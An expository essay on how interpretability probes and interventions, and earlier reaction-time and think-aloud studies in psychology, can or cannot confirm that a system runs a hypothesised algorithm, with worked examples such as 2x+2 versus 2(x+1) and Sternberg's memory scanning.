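# When finding an internal representation confirms a hypothesized algorithm in a neural network

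## What it means to confirm an algorithm

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs by examining the numbers inside it. Engineers design the training process but don't specify the procedure the network learns, so nobody has a written copy of that procedure. Researchers usually start by guessing an algorithm that would do the job, meaning a sequence of steps with intermediate results that turns an input into an output. They then search the network's internal activity for those intermediate results. They often find one and conclude that the network runs the algorithm they guessed.

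Cognitive psychologists have argued for decades about the same kind of inference, when they use reaction times, spoken reports and eye movements to work out the steps of a person's thinking. Network researchers have far better access to their subject. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, ask what the sciences of the mind would look like if scientists could record and alter any neural activity. Researchers can nearly do this with artificial networks, limited only by computing power. Better access doesn't settle the inference, though, as an example from school arithmetic shows.

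### One function, two algorithms

The vision scientist Marr (1982) used a supermarket cash register to explain the difference between a function and an algorithm. The top level of his explanation covers what the register computes and why. It adds, because addition fits our rules for paying: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods doesn't change the total, paying for them in two piles doesn't change it either, and returning an item cancels its price. The second level covers how the register adds. This involves a way of writing numbers and an algorithm for working on them, such as Arabic numerals and the school method of adding the last digits first and carrying. The bottom level is the hardware. A child with a pencil may follow the same algorithm as the register on very different hardware.

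These levels constrain one another only loosely. Even with the numerals fixed, several algorithms can usually carry out the same process, and Marr urged "extreme caution" in inferring algorithms from findings about nerve cells. He put more trust in behaviour when a task gets hard or information is missing, because different algorithms then tend to fail in different ways. Such evidence persuaded him and Tomaso Poggio that the brain does not use their first algorithm for matching the images from the two eyes. Their second algorithm served the same computational theory with different steps.

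In *Algorithms for Neural Networks*, Morrison (2024) gives a very simple example of the problem. A network learns to map 1, 2, 3 and 4 to 4, 6, 8 and 10. It might compute 2x+2, doubling the input and then adding two, or 2(x+1), adding one and then doubling.

| Input x | Intermediate value of 2x+2 | Intermediate value of 2(x+1) | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 6 |
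| 3 | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| 4 | 8 | 5 | 10 |

No list of inputs and outputs can distinguish 2(x+1) from 2x+2, because they are the same function. This is a case of mimicry, in which different processes predict exactly the same data. The obvious remedy is to look inside the network. According to a proposal that Morrison describes as standard among philosophers and in interpretability research, a network implements 2(x+1) only if some intermediate part of it corresponds to x+1, and 2x+2 only if some part corresponds to 2x.

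### Inside a network

A network turns its input into a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers. In the simplest design, each layer multiplies the numbers by its weights, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed. The numbers computed on a particular run are called activations, and they vary with the input. A representation is a pattern of activations that varies systematically with some quantity, such as a number or a board position. It may be the activation of a single unit, but often it is a direction, which is a weighted combination of many units' activations.

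Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, that is updated at each layer. Attention heads carry information from one token's stream to another's, using weights that the network computes afresh for each input. Other blocks, called multilayer perceptrons or MLPs, transform each token's stream separately. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that both kinds of component add their results to the stream. After ten layers, the stream therefore equals the original input plus everything those layers have added, including results that no later layer reads. As a result, a researcher who looks for a particular quantity in the stream has a fair chance of finding it.

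### What a probe can find

Suppose a system far simpler than any transformer reads x, stores a single number h = 2x, and outputs h + 2. It doubles x first, then adds 2. An investigator who can't see how it was built suspects that it computes 2(x + 1) by adding 1 first and then doubling, so they look for x + 1.

The usual instrument is a probe, a small model that the investigator trains to read a chosen quantity from a network's activations. The simplest kind is linear: it multiplies the activations by fixed numbers and adds a constant. Here there is one activation, so the probe has the form wh + b. The investigator runs the system on many inputs, pairs each h with the correct value of x+1, and fits w and b. The best fit is w = 1/2 and b = 1, because

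h/2 + 1 = 2x/2 + 1 = x + 1.

The error is zero on both old and new inputs. x+1 is therefore decodable by every ordinary standard, even though the system never adds one to its input.

Existing safeguards for probes don't catch this. In a control task, the same probe has to learn random labels, and if it can learn those too, its success shows only that the probe is powerful. The probe for x+1 passes this test because a straight line can't fit random labels on more than a few inputs. Another safeguard is to prefer simple probes, and a linear probe is about as simple as a probe can be. Both are meant to catch a probe so flexible that it computes the quantity itself. Here the problem is that 2x and x+1 carry the same information, and a linear probe can read off any linear function of what the system stores.

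### What an intervention can find

Probing is observation. An intervention changes the activations during a run, and the investigator watches what happens to the output.

The crudest intervention is ablation, which removes activity, for example by setting it to zero. If the behaviour suffers, the network needed that activity. Setting h to zero in the toy system makes it output 2 for every input, which shows that h matters but fits both algorithms. If h stands for 2x, ablation sets 2x to 0, and adding 2 gives 2. If h/2 + 1 stands for x + 1, ablation sets x + 1 to 1, and doubling gives 2.

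Patching is more precise. The investigator runs the network on one input, records some activations, and inserts them into a run on a different input. An interchange intervention is a patch that should give one variable of the hypothesised algorithm the value it would have had on the other input. The investigator then checks whether the network's output changes as the algorithm's would. Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of these experiments in which the two outputs match.

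Suppose the investigator runs the toy system on 3, records h = 6, and puts that value into a run on 1. The output changes from 4 to 8. The algorithm 2x+2 predicts this, since 6 + 2 = 8. The algorithm 2(x+1) predicts it too, because h = 6 corresponds to x+1 = 4, and twice 4 is 8. Both algorithms also predict the output for every other pair of inputs, so the IIA is 100% for both.

The agreement holds even for values that no input would produce. Suppose the investigator wants to set "x+1" to an arbitrary number v. Under the map h/2 + 1, this means setting h to 2v − 2. The system then adds two and outputs 2v, exactly as an algorithm that doubles x+1 should. So the hypothesis 2(x+1) passes the probe, the ablation and every possible intervention on h, even though the designer built the system to double x first.

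The hypothesis passes because of the map between h and x+1. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) makes the general point that whether a network implements an algorithm is always relative to an alignment, a statement of which internal activity stands for which variable. If the investigator had required h itself to equal x+1, with no rescaling, the hypothesis would have failed, because setting h to 5 gives 7, where doubling predicts 10. The result depends on which maps the investigator allows, so the investigator needs a reason for allowing those and not others. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that if the maps are unrestricted, then under mild conditions any algorithm aligns perfectly with any network. Papers rarely state their assumptions about this. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, audited ten interpretability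 papers that they had picked for the purpose and found that none had a section on the assumptions its causal claims required.

One possible objection is that there is nothing here to discover, because 2x and x+1 may be one quantity on two scales, like Celsius and Fahrenheit, so that a system that stores one also stores the other. This seems right for the toy system's present behaviour, but it would also empty the original claim, since "the system adds first" would no longer rule out "the system doubles first". Geiger and colleagues largely agree with the objection. They are inclined to count a network as implementing an algorithm whenever some relabelling of its variables makes the interventions match, because such a match already lets an experimenter control the network. They add that the labels matter for predicting new cases, where a match built on variables foreign to the way the system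 works is little help. Morrison also goes beyond present behaviour, proposing to separate the two algorithms by how fast a network learns related functions.

Interventions are much better at distinguishing algorithms that aren't relabellings of each other. For example, a system could memorise four answers by storing the code 2, 4, 6 or 8 for the input and looking up the output in a table. Probing and patching among the four inputs would give the same results as before. Setting h to 5, a value that none of the four inputs produces, is a discriminating test, meaning one for which the two algorithms predict different results: the doubling system outputs 7, while the table has no entry for 5. The same test can't distinguish 2x+2 from 2(x+1).

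### How much a result confirms

Most real tests fall somewhere between useless and decisive, and probability theory gives a way to measure where. In what philosophers call Bayesian confirmation theory, the subject of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, a result supports a hypothesis to the extent that the hypothesis made the result more likely than its rivals did:

odds after = odds before × P(result if the hypothesis is true) / P(result if a rival is true)

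The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. Suppose a researcher expects to find a certain representation with probability 0.95 if the network runs the hypothesised algorithm, and with probability 0.80 if it runs one of the rivals, perhaps because the rivals also need the quantity or something correlated with it. The ratio is about 1.2, so finding the representation should raise the researcher's confidence in the hypothesised algorithm from 50% to about 54%. A test with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has a ratio of 9 and should raise it from 50% to 90%. Matching that would take thirteen independent results of the weaker sort, and results from the same probe on thirteen neighbouring layers are not independent.

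The researcher would have learned more from not finding the representation. The probability of not finding it is 0.05 if the network uses the algorithm and 0.20 if it doesn't, so a failure would lower the probability that the network uses the algorithm from 50% to 20%. This assumes the probe was good enough to find the quantity if it was there.

The same arithmetic applies to brain imaging. Papers often inferred that participants were using language because a brain region was active that language had activated in other studies. Poldrack, in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006), called this step "reverse inference" and measured its strength in a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons. A cube of tissue in Broca's area, the textbook language region, was active in 166 of 869 comparisons that involved language (19.1%) and in 199 of 2,353 that didn't (8.5%).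 The ratio of these rates is 2.3, which would raise the probability that language was involved from 50% to 69%. By a common convention, a ratio under 3 is weak evidence, 3 to 10 is moderate and more than 10 is strong. Shrinking the cube from 20 millimetres across to 4 made it more selective and raised the ratio to 4.5. Poldrack points out that inferences from behavioural data have the same weakness.

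Poldrack could count the cases in which language wasn't involved. Network researchers have no such database, so the probability they assign to a result "if a rival is true" depends on which rivals they have thought of. Suppose the toy system answers correctly on numbers outside its training set, and this result has a probability of 0.95 if the system runs 2x+2 and 0.05 if it has memorised a table. If the table is the only rival considered and each starts at 50%, the result raises the probability of 2x+2 to 95%. If 2(x+1) is also considered, with the same 0.95, and the rivals' 50% is split equally between it and the table, the result raises 2x+2 to only 66%. It also raises 2(x+1) from 25% to 33%, while the table falls to about 2%. The test leaves 2x+2 twice as probable as 2(x+1), as it was before, because the result is equally likely under both.

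Nobody can list every rival to a hypothesis. The full alternative is what Titelbaum (2024) calls the catchall, the statement that the hypothesis is false, and it's often unclear what that statement predicts. Titelbaum's example is the statement that general relativity is false. "The network does not run 2x+2" is no more informative, so a probability such as 90% for the hypothesis depends on which rivals were considered and may drop when somebody adds a good one.

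### Four claims

Researchers who report that a network "represents" or "computes" a quantity may mean any of four things:

1. The quantity is decodable: a probe can read it from the activations.
2. The network uses the quantity in producing its output.
3. The quantity plays the role that the algorithm gives it.
4. The network implements the whole algorithm.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) draw much the same distinctions in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, using both the history of neuroscience and work on neural networks.

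The best-documented gap is between what a probe can decode and what the network uses. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer to count black shapes in an image, which it did with perfect accuracy, and then probed and patched it layer by layer. In the final layers, a probe could read the total count from the image patches containing objects more than 90% of the time, but swapping those patches' activations between images did not change the answer. In the middle layers, the same patches gave the probe only weak information, yet replacing the object's activations in a one-object image with the same object's activations from a two-object image changed the answer from 1 to 2. The experiment used a single network and 20 pairs of images, so it doesn't establish how common such mismatches are. It does show that they occur in both directions,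 and that a weak probe result is a poor reason to rule a component out.

Part of the explanation may be statistical. According to *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026), sampling noise makes even directions that the network ignores correlate slightly with the target, and a probe with no penalty on its weights can favour them. One response is amnesic probing, in which the experimenter deletes only the direction that the probe found and checks whether the network's behaviour changes. The 2021 study that introduced this method found, according to *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), that a property's probing score need not correlate with its importance for the task.

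Tests of whether a network uses a quantity can also mislead. Barez and colleagues caution that if deleting the quantity changes nothing, the network may hold a second copy or have another way to reach the answer. An intervention that does impair behavior can be misleading too. Hu and colleagues give the example of a song region in the zebra finch brain. Temporarily silencing it stops the bird singing at once, but after a permanent lesion the song comes back. The sudden silencing had disrupted circuits downstream, so the loss of song was weaker evidence about the region's own function than it seemed.

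To show that a quantity plays a particular role, an experimenter has to predict how the output will change, not just that it will get worse. Geiger and colleagues require that a representation be able to misrepresent. If the network holds the wrong value, its answer should be wrong in the corresponding way. For example, a system working on x = 1 that has "x+1" set to 4 should output 8, not just any value other than 4. This test is much stricter than ablation, and most rival hypotheses will fail it, but the toy system passes it under both descriptions.

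A network implements the whole algorithm when every step is present and the steps connect as the algorithm specifies. Components with known roles can still fit together in several ways. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on mice in which both halves of a motor-planning area held activity that predicted the animal's next movement. Each half might have sustained its own activity, the two might have kept redundant copies, or each might have depended on the other. When the experimenters briefly silenced one half, its activity quickly returned. When they silenced both, the activity had not recovered by the end of the waiting period. These results suggested that the halves were partly redundant and that each could restore the other, which recordings alone could not have revealed.

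The algorithm may also account for only part of the behaviour. Interpretability researchers often describe a mechanism as a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections that they think produces a behaviour. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variation in that behaviour. A network could run the hypothesised algorithm faithfully inside the circuit and produce the remaining variation in some other way.

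## Reaction times and memory search

The psychologists who first timed mental processes could only choose what a person saw, record the answer and measure how long it took. They had no activations to probe or patch. One of their most studied tasks is deciding whether a digit belongs to a short list that the person has just memorised. The response times were very regular and suggested an obvious algorithm, but a few years later several researchers showed that a different algorithm would produce the same times.

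### Sternberg's experiment

Sternberg (1966), in *High-Speed Scanning in Human Memory*, showed students a list of one to six different digits, one at a time for 1.2 seconds each. After a two-second delay and a warning signal, a test digit appeared. The student pulled one lever if it had been in the list and another if it hadn't, then tried to recall the list in order. At every list length, the test digit had been in the list on half the trials. Students pulled the wrong lever on only 1.3% of trials, so forgetting can't explain much of the pattern in their reaction times.

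Averaged over eight students, each extra digit added 37.9 milliseconds. For a list of n digits,

mean response time ≈ 397 + 38n ms.

A straight line accounted for 99.4% of the variance in the means. Sternberg concluded that people compare the test digit with the memorised digits one after another. On this reading, the slope is the time one comparison takes, and the 397 ms covers everything that doesn't depend on the length of the list, such as seeing the test digit and moving the hand. This implies a speed of 25 to 30 digits a second, about four times as fast as people can say digits silently. The students reported rehearsing the list silently, but rehearsal would have been too slow to account for the comparisons, so Sternberg treated it as a separate process that keeps the list in memory.

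Sternberg also used the difference between "yes" and "no" trials to infer when the search stops. To answer "no" correctly, a serial search has to check all n digits. If it stopped as soon as it found a match, a "yes" would take (n + 1)/2 comparisons on average. For six digits, that is 3.5 comparisons instead of 6, which would take about 95 ms less. Reaction time would then rise half as steeply with n for "yes" answers as for "no" answers.

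The two lines were nearly parallel. In the first experiment their slopes differed by 9.6 ms per digit, mostly because "yes" answers to one-digit lists were unusually fast. For lists of two to six digits the difference was 3.1 ms, with a standard error of 3.2. A second experiment, in which six students kept the same list for a whole block of trials, gave a slope of 38.3 ms per digit and a difference of only 1.6 ms. Sternberg inferred that the search is exhaustive, meaning that it runs to the end of the list even after finding the digit. Such a search could be faster than one that stops at the match if pausing after each comparison to check for a match took longer than finishing the list.

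### A parallel search with the same times

Sternberg considered whether people compare the test digit with the whole list at once. Such a parallel search can also slow down as the list grows. If each comparison takes a random amount of time and the person waits for the slowest, six comparisons will usually take longer than two.

To see how much longer, suppose that an unfinished comparison always has the same chance of finishing in the next instant, at a rate u. Its duration then follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/u. When n such comparisons run independently, the first to finish does so at rate nu, the next at rate (n − 1)u, and so on, so the slowest takes on average

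(1/u)(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n).

This grows more and more slowly as n increases. Sternberg applied an upper bound that also holds for other distributions and found that the students' times rose too steeply for any parallel search with independent comparison times.

The bound assumes that a longer list doesn't slow down the work on each digit. Suppose instead that the person has a fixed total rate u, splits it equally among the unfinished comparisons, and reallocates it whenever one finishes. With n digits, each comparison runs at rate u/n and their combined rate is u, so the first one finishes after 1/u on average. The remaining n − 1 comparisons then run at u/(n − 1) each, and their combined rate is again u. The mean wait for the next finish is therefore always 1/u, and the mean time for the whole list is n/u, the same as in a serial search that takes 1/u per digit.

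With four digits and 1/u = 38 ms, each comparison starts at a quarter of the total rate and would take 152 ms on average if it stayed there. Because four are running at once, the first finishes after 38 ms on average. The other three then speed up to a third of the total rate each, and the next finishes 38 ms later on average. Two more average gaps of 38 ms bring the total to 152 ms, the same as a serial search that makes four comparisons of 38 ms each. Without the reallocation, each comparison would stay at a quarter of the total rate, and the mean time to finish all four would be about 317 ms.

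| Digits in list | Serial search | Parallel, full speed for every digit | Parallel, fixed total rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 ms | 38 ms | 38 ms |
| 2 | 76 ms | 57 ms | 76 ms |
| 4 | 152 ms | 79 ms | 152 ms |
| 6 | 228 ms | 93 ms | 228 ms |

If the serial comparisons also have exponential durations, the two searches match in their entire distribution of times, not only in their means, because each search time is the sum of n independent exponential gaps with the same mean. The order of completion doesn't distinguish them either, because in the parallel search every unfinished digit is equally likely to finish next, as in a serial search that goes through the list in random order. The likelihood ratio between the two is therefore exactly 1, however many trials the experimenter runs.

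### What the argument refuted

In *Serial vs. Parallel Processing* (1990), the mathematical psychologist James Townsend recounts that several researchers, including him, noticed around 1970 that parallel models with limited capacity could produce the same line as serial models. Theorems published in 1976 and 1977 extended the equivalence to wide classes of serial and parallel models.

The argument showed that a straight line isn't enough to infer a serial search, though a serial search is still possible because it predicts the line equally well. Sternberg's results also still rule out parallel searches that work on every digit independently and at full speed, which Townsend counts as a significant result. For Townsend, a rising line primarily shows that capacity is limited, which may be because the search checks items one at a time or because it divides effort among them. A flat line is better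 evidence against a serial search, which would have to speed up each comparison in proportion to the length of the list to produce one, and that is hard to believe.

Some psychologists kept the serial interpretation because it was simpler. Townsend replies that simplicity doesn't clearly favour it. For example, a rising line can become almost flat with practice, and it may be simpler to suppose that a parallel process gained capacity than that a serial process became parallel. Townsend also objects to calling the process serial by convention, because people soon forget that the label was only a convention.

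Some experiments also cast doubt on the inference that the search is exhaustive. *Individual differences in Sternberg's memory scanning task* (Corbin and Marquer, 2009) reviews experiments in which response times depended on where in the list the digit had appeared, or in which the "yes" and "no" slopes differed. Exhaustive models can't produce these effects. Models that stop at a match can produce them, as well as the equal slopes that Sternberg found. Sternberg has continued to defend exhaustive scanning, arguing that many of the conflicting results come from changed procedures, such as showing the whole list at once, and that the original procedures still give the original pattern.

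In *Experimental Discrimination of the World's Simplest and Most Antipodal Models*, Townsend, Yang and Burns (2011) call serial and parallel models "shockingly hard to tell apart". They list three other properties that researchers have often confused with this distinction: when the search stops, whether the items affect one another, and how capacity changes with load.

Researchers now also apply the slope method to AI models. In *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, Wick (2026) gave models that accept images several classic visual search tasks and used the number of reasoning tokens per trial as a stand-in for reaction time. When a single feature distinguished the target, the count stayed flat as the number of items grew. When only a combination of features distinguished it, the count rose, as human reaction times do. A control for image resolution indicated that the extra tokens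 came from searching rather than from difficulty seeing small shapes. Townsend's point applies here too. The models use more tokens on larger displays, but this doesn't establish that they check the items one by one, because a model can draw on the whole image for every token.

### Varying two items separately

If changing the number of items can't distinguish the two architectures, an experimenter can use a test Townsend describes, in which every item on display is a target and the person may answer on finding any of them. A serial search takes the same time however many targets there are, because the first item checked is always a target. Most parallel searches get faster with more targets, because one of them is likely to finish sooner. Results from visual displays have mostly favoured parallel processing. But this test can't distinguish a serial search from a parallel search with a fixed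 total rate, because the first item in that parallel search finishes after 1/u on average, however many items there are.

A more powerful method keeps the number of items at two and varies how hard each one is. It descends from a method that Sternberg introduced in 1969, and Fific (2014), in *Double jeopardy in inferring cognitive processes*, gives a clear account of its current form. The person memorises two items and then sees a test item that matches neither, so they have to check both before answering "no". An item that closely resembles the test item takes longer to reject. The experimenter can therefore make each item slow (L) or fast (H), which gives four conditions: LL, LH, HL and HH. The mean interaction contrast is

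MIC = (RT_LL − RT_LH) − (RT_HL − RT_HH),

where RT is the mean response time in a condition. The first bracket is the delay from slowing the second item when the first is already slow, and the second bracket is the same delay when the first is fast.

Suppose a fast item takes 40 ms and a slow one 100 ms. A serial search takes the sum of the two times, so slowing the second item always adds 60 ms and the contrast is zero. A parallel search ends when the slower item is finished. Slowing the second item adds nothing if the first is already slow and 60 ms if the first is fast, so the contrast is −60 ms. Fific also considers coactive processing, in which the evidence from both items is added into a single total and the person responds when the total is large enough. The contrast is then positive. For example, it is 40 ms if a fast item supplies three units of evidence per millisecond, a slow one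 supplies one, and the person needs 240 units.

| Architecture | LL | LH or HL | HH | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serial | 200 ms | 140 ms | 80 ms | 0 |
| Parallel | 100 ms | 100 ms | 40 ms | −60 ms |
| Coactive | 120 ms | 60 ms | 40 ms | +40 ms |

A contrast near zero is awkward evidence, because a weak manipulation or too few trials would produce one as well. The distributions of times help here. Let S(t) be the share of trials on which the person has not yet responded at time t. The survivor interaction contrast applies the same formula to these shares at every moment:

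SIC(t) = [S_LL(t) − S_LH(t)] − [S_HL(t) − S_HH(t)].

In the serial example, the curve stays at zero until the HH trials finish at 80 ms, when it drops to −1. It jumps to +1 when the LH and HL trials finish at 140 ms, and stays there until the LL trials finish at 200 ms. In the parallel example, the curve is −1 from 40 to 100 ms and never goes above zero. Real times vary, which smooths the steps but keeps the shapes. *Second-order facial features are processed analytically in composite faces*, a 2025 study applying the method to face perception, summarises the shapes: a serial process gives equal negative and positive areas, a parallel one gives an entirely negative curve, and a coactive one gives a small dip followed by a larger positive area. The total area under the curve equals the mean contrast. A serial search therefore predicts a specific shape, which is much less likely to arise by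 accident than a mean near zero.

These predictions assume that changing one item affects only the time spent on that item, and that the two times are independent. Because the number of items never changes, it doesn't matter if people work more slowly on two items than on one. But the assumptions exclude the parallel search that imitated Sternberg's line. In that search, a harder first item uses its share of the total rate for longer, which delays the second item too. Both items are finished once the person has done the total work, which is the sum of the work each item requires. The contrast is therefore zero, and the whole curve is the same as for a serial search. So a clearly negative contrast is evidence against serial search, but a zero contrast doesn't rule out this particular parallel search.

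### Differences between people

Townsend and Fific used this method on five people, who each completed around 44 blocks of 128 trials. In each trial, participants memorised two nonsense words, each with consonants from either F, S and V or L, M and N. The test word appeared 0.7 or 2 seconds after the second memorised word. Someone who has memorised FAS and NAM and then sees LAM should reject FAS quickly and NAM slowly. Fific later reanalysed each person's data separately, interpreting a contrast as parallel search if it was significantly below zero and as serial search if it didn't differ significantly from zero.

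| Participant | Contrast, 0.7 s delay | Reading | Contrast, 2 s delay | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −12 ms | serial | +7 ms | serial |
| 2 | −5 ms | serial | −21 ms | serial |
| 3 | −37 ms | parallel | −43 ms | parallel |
| 4 | +15 ms | serial | −27 ms | parallel |
| 5 | +10 ms | serial | −36 ms | parallel |

Participant 1 appeared to search serially at both delays, and participant 3 appeared to search in parallel at both. Participants 4 and 5 switched from serial to parallel search at the longer delay, which surprised the experimenters because earlier work had suggested that a short delay would encourage parallel search. Participant 2's −21 ms narrowly missed significance in the reanalysis but was significant in the original analysis, where it was counted as parallel. The curves for whole distributions mostly agreed with the means. Five participants are too few to explain the switch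 or to estimate how common each pattern is.

Averaging these people gives a statistically significant contrast of −15 ms. A researcher who saw only this average would conclude that everyone searches in parallel, which is wrong for six of the ten cases in the table. The original report said the averages would look serial, so the same data have supported two different conclusions about a typical person, and neither describes all five people. An average can even suggest a process that nobody uses. If half the participants were parallel and half coactive, their negative and positive contrasts could cancel out, making the group appear serial.

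To measure how much this distorts the results, Fific added two visual search experiments, for a total of 26 data sets, one for each person in each condition. Applying the full method to individuals classified 12 sets as serial, 4 as parallel and 9 as coactive, and left one unclassified. Fific then averaged across people and replaced the four conditions with a simpler measure, the number of items that differed clearly from the test item. The mean times formed an almost perfect straight line when plotted against that number, so the usual rule for interpreting such lines classified all 26 sets as serial.

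These results favour testing a few people very thoroughly. *Small is beautiful*, a 2018 defence of that approach, adds that reliable differences between people in how two factors interact would probably be enough to make researchers consider other architectures. Large samples can also uncover individual differences if researchers collect more than response times. Corbin and Marquer gave Sternberg's task to 72 psychology students and asked them after each block how they had done it. Only some had to recall the list after answering, as in Sternberg's 1966 experiment. In an earlier study by the same researchers, a straight line had explained about 98% of the variance in mean times with or without recall, which looks like a clean replication. The students nevertheless described three kinds of search. One stopped at a match. Another seemed immediate, and Corbin and Marquer identify it with a parallel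 search of limited capacity. The third, exhaustive search, appeared only in some of the students who had to recall the list. This evidence relies on people's ability to report a process that takes a fraction of a second.

### Whole distributions in a visual search task

*Distributional signatures of computation* (Van Valkenhoef, Schuman and colleagues, 2026) compared people with three computer models. People looked for a 7 × 7 pixel emoticon hidden among random black and white pixels, in images of 400 to nearly 320,000 pixels. The first model samples locations at random and builds a map of where the target probably is. The second builds the same kind of map but always samples the most likely location. The third is a small neural network that examines a 90 × 90 pixel window in parallel, moves the window to random places, and looks again wherever something seems to match. It doesn't remember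 where it has looked.

Mean search time rose roughly linearly with image size in all three models and in the human data. The slopes did not help choose among the models, because a model's steps have no fixed length in seconds. To compare the distributions, the researchers divided each search time by the number of pixels in the image, which let them pool images of different sizes. The human distribution had many short times and a long tail of slow ones. The neural network's distribution was closest to this shape, followed by the guided sampler's and then the random sampler's.

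The human data in these plots come from one participant, who completed 1,398 trials. The statistical ranking of the models leaves that participant out and uses the other 93 people, who completed 171 trials each on average, and two different measures of fit gave the same order. The ranking is therefore better supported than the plots alone suggest. It still depends on dividing times by image size, which makes sense only if a person's search time grows in proportion to the number of pixels. The human trend that the researchers present as evidence for this comes from the single participant.

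The network was also only the best of three candidates. Its search time includes a verification time that grows with image size, which neither sampler has, so its better fit may come partly from that addition rather than from how it searches. Van Valkenhoef and colleagues acknowledge that different mechanisms may produce similar distributions. The serial search and the parallel search with a fixed total rate produce identical distributions when comparison times are exponential.

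## Think-aloud reports and models' accounts of their own reasoning

A reaction time gives an experimenter one number per trial, and very different processes can produce the same number. A person who talks while solving a problem reports a series of intermediate results, which a hypothesised process must produce in the same order. But people can give fluent accounts of steps they never took.

### Protocol analysis

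Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who wrote some of the earliest AI programs, made spoken reports central to their research on problem solving. They asked people to say whatever they were thinking as they worked, and called the transcript a protocol. They divided each protocol into short statements, worked out what the person knew at each point, and tried to write a program that went through the same sequence.

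One of their puzzles was DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, in which each letter stands for a digit and D is 5. The last column is D + D, so T is 0 with 1 to carry. The next column is L + L + 1, so R must be odd. A program that tried digits one after another would reach the same answer, but it would not need to work out that R is odd before trying a value for L. If a solver says that R is odd before trying any value for L, trial and error is a poor explanation of what they are doing.

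Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, proposed a theory of when think-aloud reports are good evidence. They treated a spoken report as a kind of behaviour, like a reaction time or an eye movement, and asked how people produce it, without assuming that people can observe their own thinking. In their theory, whatever a person is attending to is in short-term memory, which holds only a few items at a time, and someone thinking aloud puts those items into words.

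The theory predicts which steps people can report. Someone multiplying 17 by 45 in their head may hold the carried 3, then 315, then 765 in short-term memory, and can report each of them. Adding 3 and 4 leaves no intermediate steps to report, because people retrieve 7 directly from memory. Practice also leaves fewer steps to report in longer tasks, because the intermediate results stop passing through short-term memory.

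It also predicts when talking will interfere with the task:

| What the person does | Predicted effect on the task |
|---|---|
| Says words they already have in mind | None |
| Puts an image or other non-verbal thought into words | Slower, but with the same steps |
| Selects, explains or infers something for the experimenter | The steps themselves may change |

How much a report tells us also depends on what the experimenter asks. People asked "Did you use X as a subgoal?" could easily say yes whether or not they had, so the likelihood ratio for a yes is close to 1. If someone mentions X unprompted while working towards it, the remark is much harder to explain unless they had X in mind. People asked "How did you do these tasks?" after many trials may describe how one ought to do them rather than how they did.

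### Asking people why

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements and choices. In their view, people who are asked why they did something name a cause that seems plausible, and they are right only when the real cause also seems plausible.

In one of their studies, 52 passers-by judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody gave its position as a reason. When the interviewers asked about position directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

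In another experiment, 81 students memorised word pairs. Nisbett and Wilson expected learning "ocean–moon", for example, to make a student more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the share of target answers rose from 10% to 20%. When explaining their answers, the students almost never mentioned the word pairs and instead said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

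It's hard to say that any particular student was wrong, though. If 10% would have given the target word anyway, the cues account for only about half of the 20% who gave it, and a student who mentioned their mother may have belonged to the other half. When the experimenters asked directly, about a third of the students said the word pairs had probably had an effect. For each of the eight words, Nisbett and Wilson divided the number of students who reported an influence by the number they estimated had been influenced. The ratios ranged from 0, meaning that nobody reported the influence, to 244%, meaning that more than twice as many students reported an influence as were estimated to have been influenced.

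In Norman Maier's 1931 experiment, which Nisbett and Wilson also discuss, people had to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to hold at once. The difficult solution was to weight one cord and swing it. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord in motion, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned the moving cord, even under persistent questioning. As a control, some people had earlier watched Maier twirl a weight on a cord, a hint he had found useless. All of them said that this hint had helped and that the moving cord hadn't. If they had been remembering what prompted the idea, they should have named the moving cord.

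Nisbett and Wilson chose the situations they studied largely because they expected people to explain their behavior wrongly, so their results don't show how often everyday explanations are wrong. They add that their own predictions about what would influence people were no more accurate than the participants' reports.

Ericsson and Simon replied that inaccurate reports arise when experimenters ask for information that people never attended to and so have to infer. A shopper may well be able to report thoughts about the stockings, but the effect of position shows up only in a comparison of many shoppers, which no shopper can make by introspection. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) similarly argues that people who cite the stocking study against introspection have misidentified what introspection is supposed to detect.

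The two sides agree on a good deal, including that people who explained their motives afterwards did no better than outside observers. Maier's puzzle is harder for Ericsson and Simon to explain, because the solvers presumably saw the cord move. They could argue that the solvers recognised the solution when they saw the movement, since recognition may take only 50 to 100 milliseconds and leaves no intermediate steps in short-term memory.

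### Whether talking changes the task

Even an accurate report may describe a process that talking has altered. Experimenters check for this by comparing people who talk with people who work silently. In a 1973 experiment by Karpf, 40 people who thought aloud while learning to discriminate patterns solved about as many problems as 20 who stayed silent, but took about 50% longer. Newell and Simon compared seven people who talked while looking for logic proofs with 64 who didn't. Both groups explored much the same paths, including the dead ends, although seven people are too few to rule out small differences.

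Asking for reasons has a larger effect. Gagné and Smith (1962) had people justify each move in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. These people found shorter solutions than those who didn't have to give reasons, and did better on a harder version afterwards.

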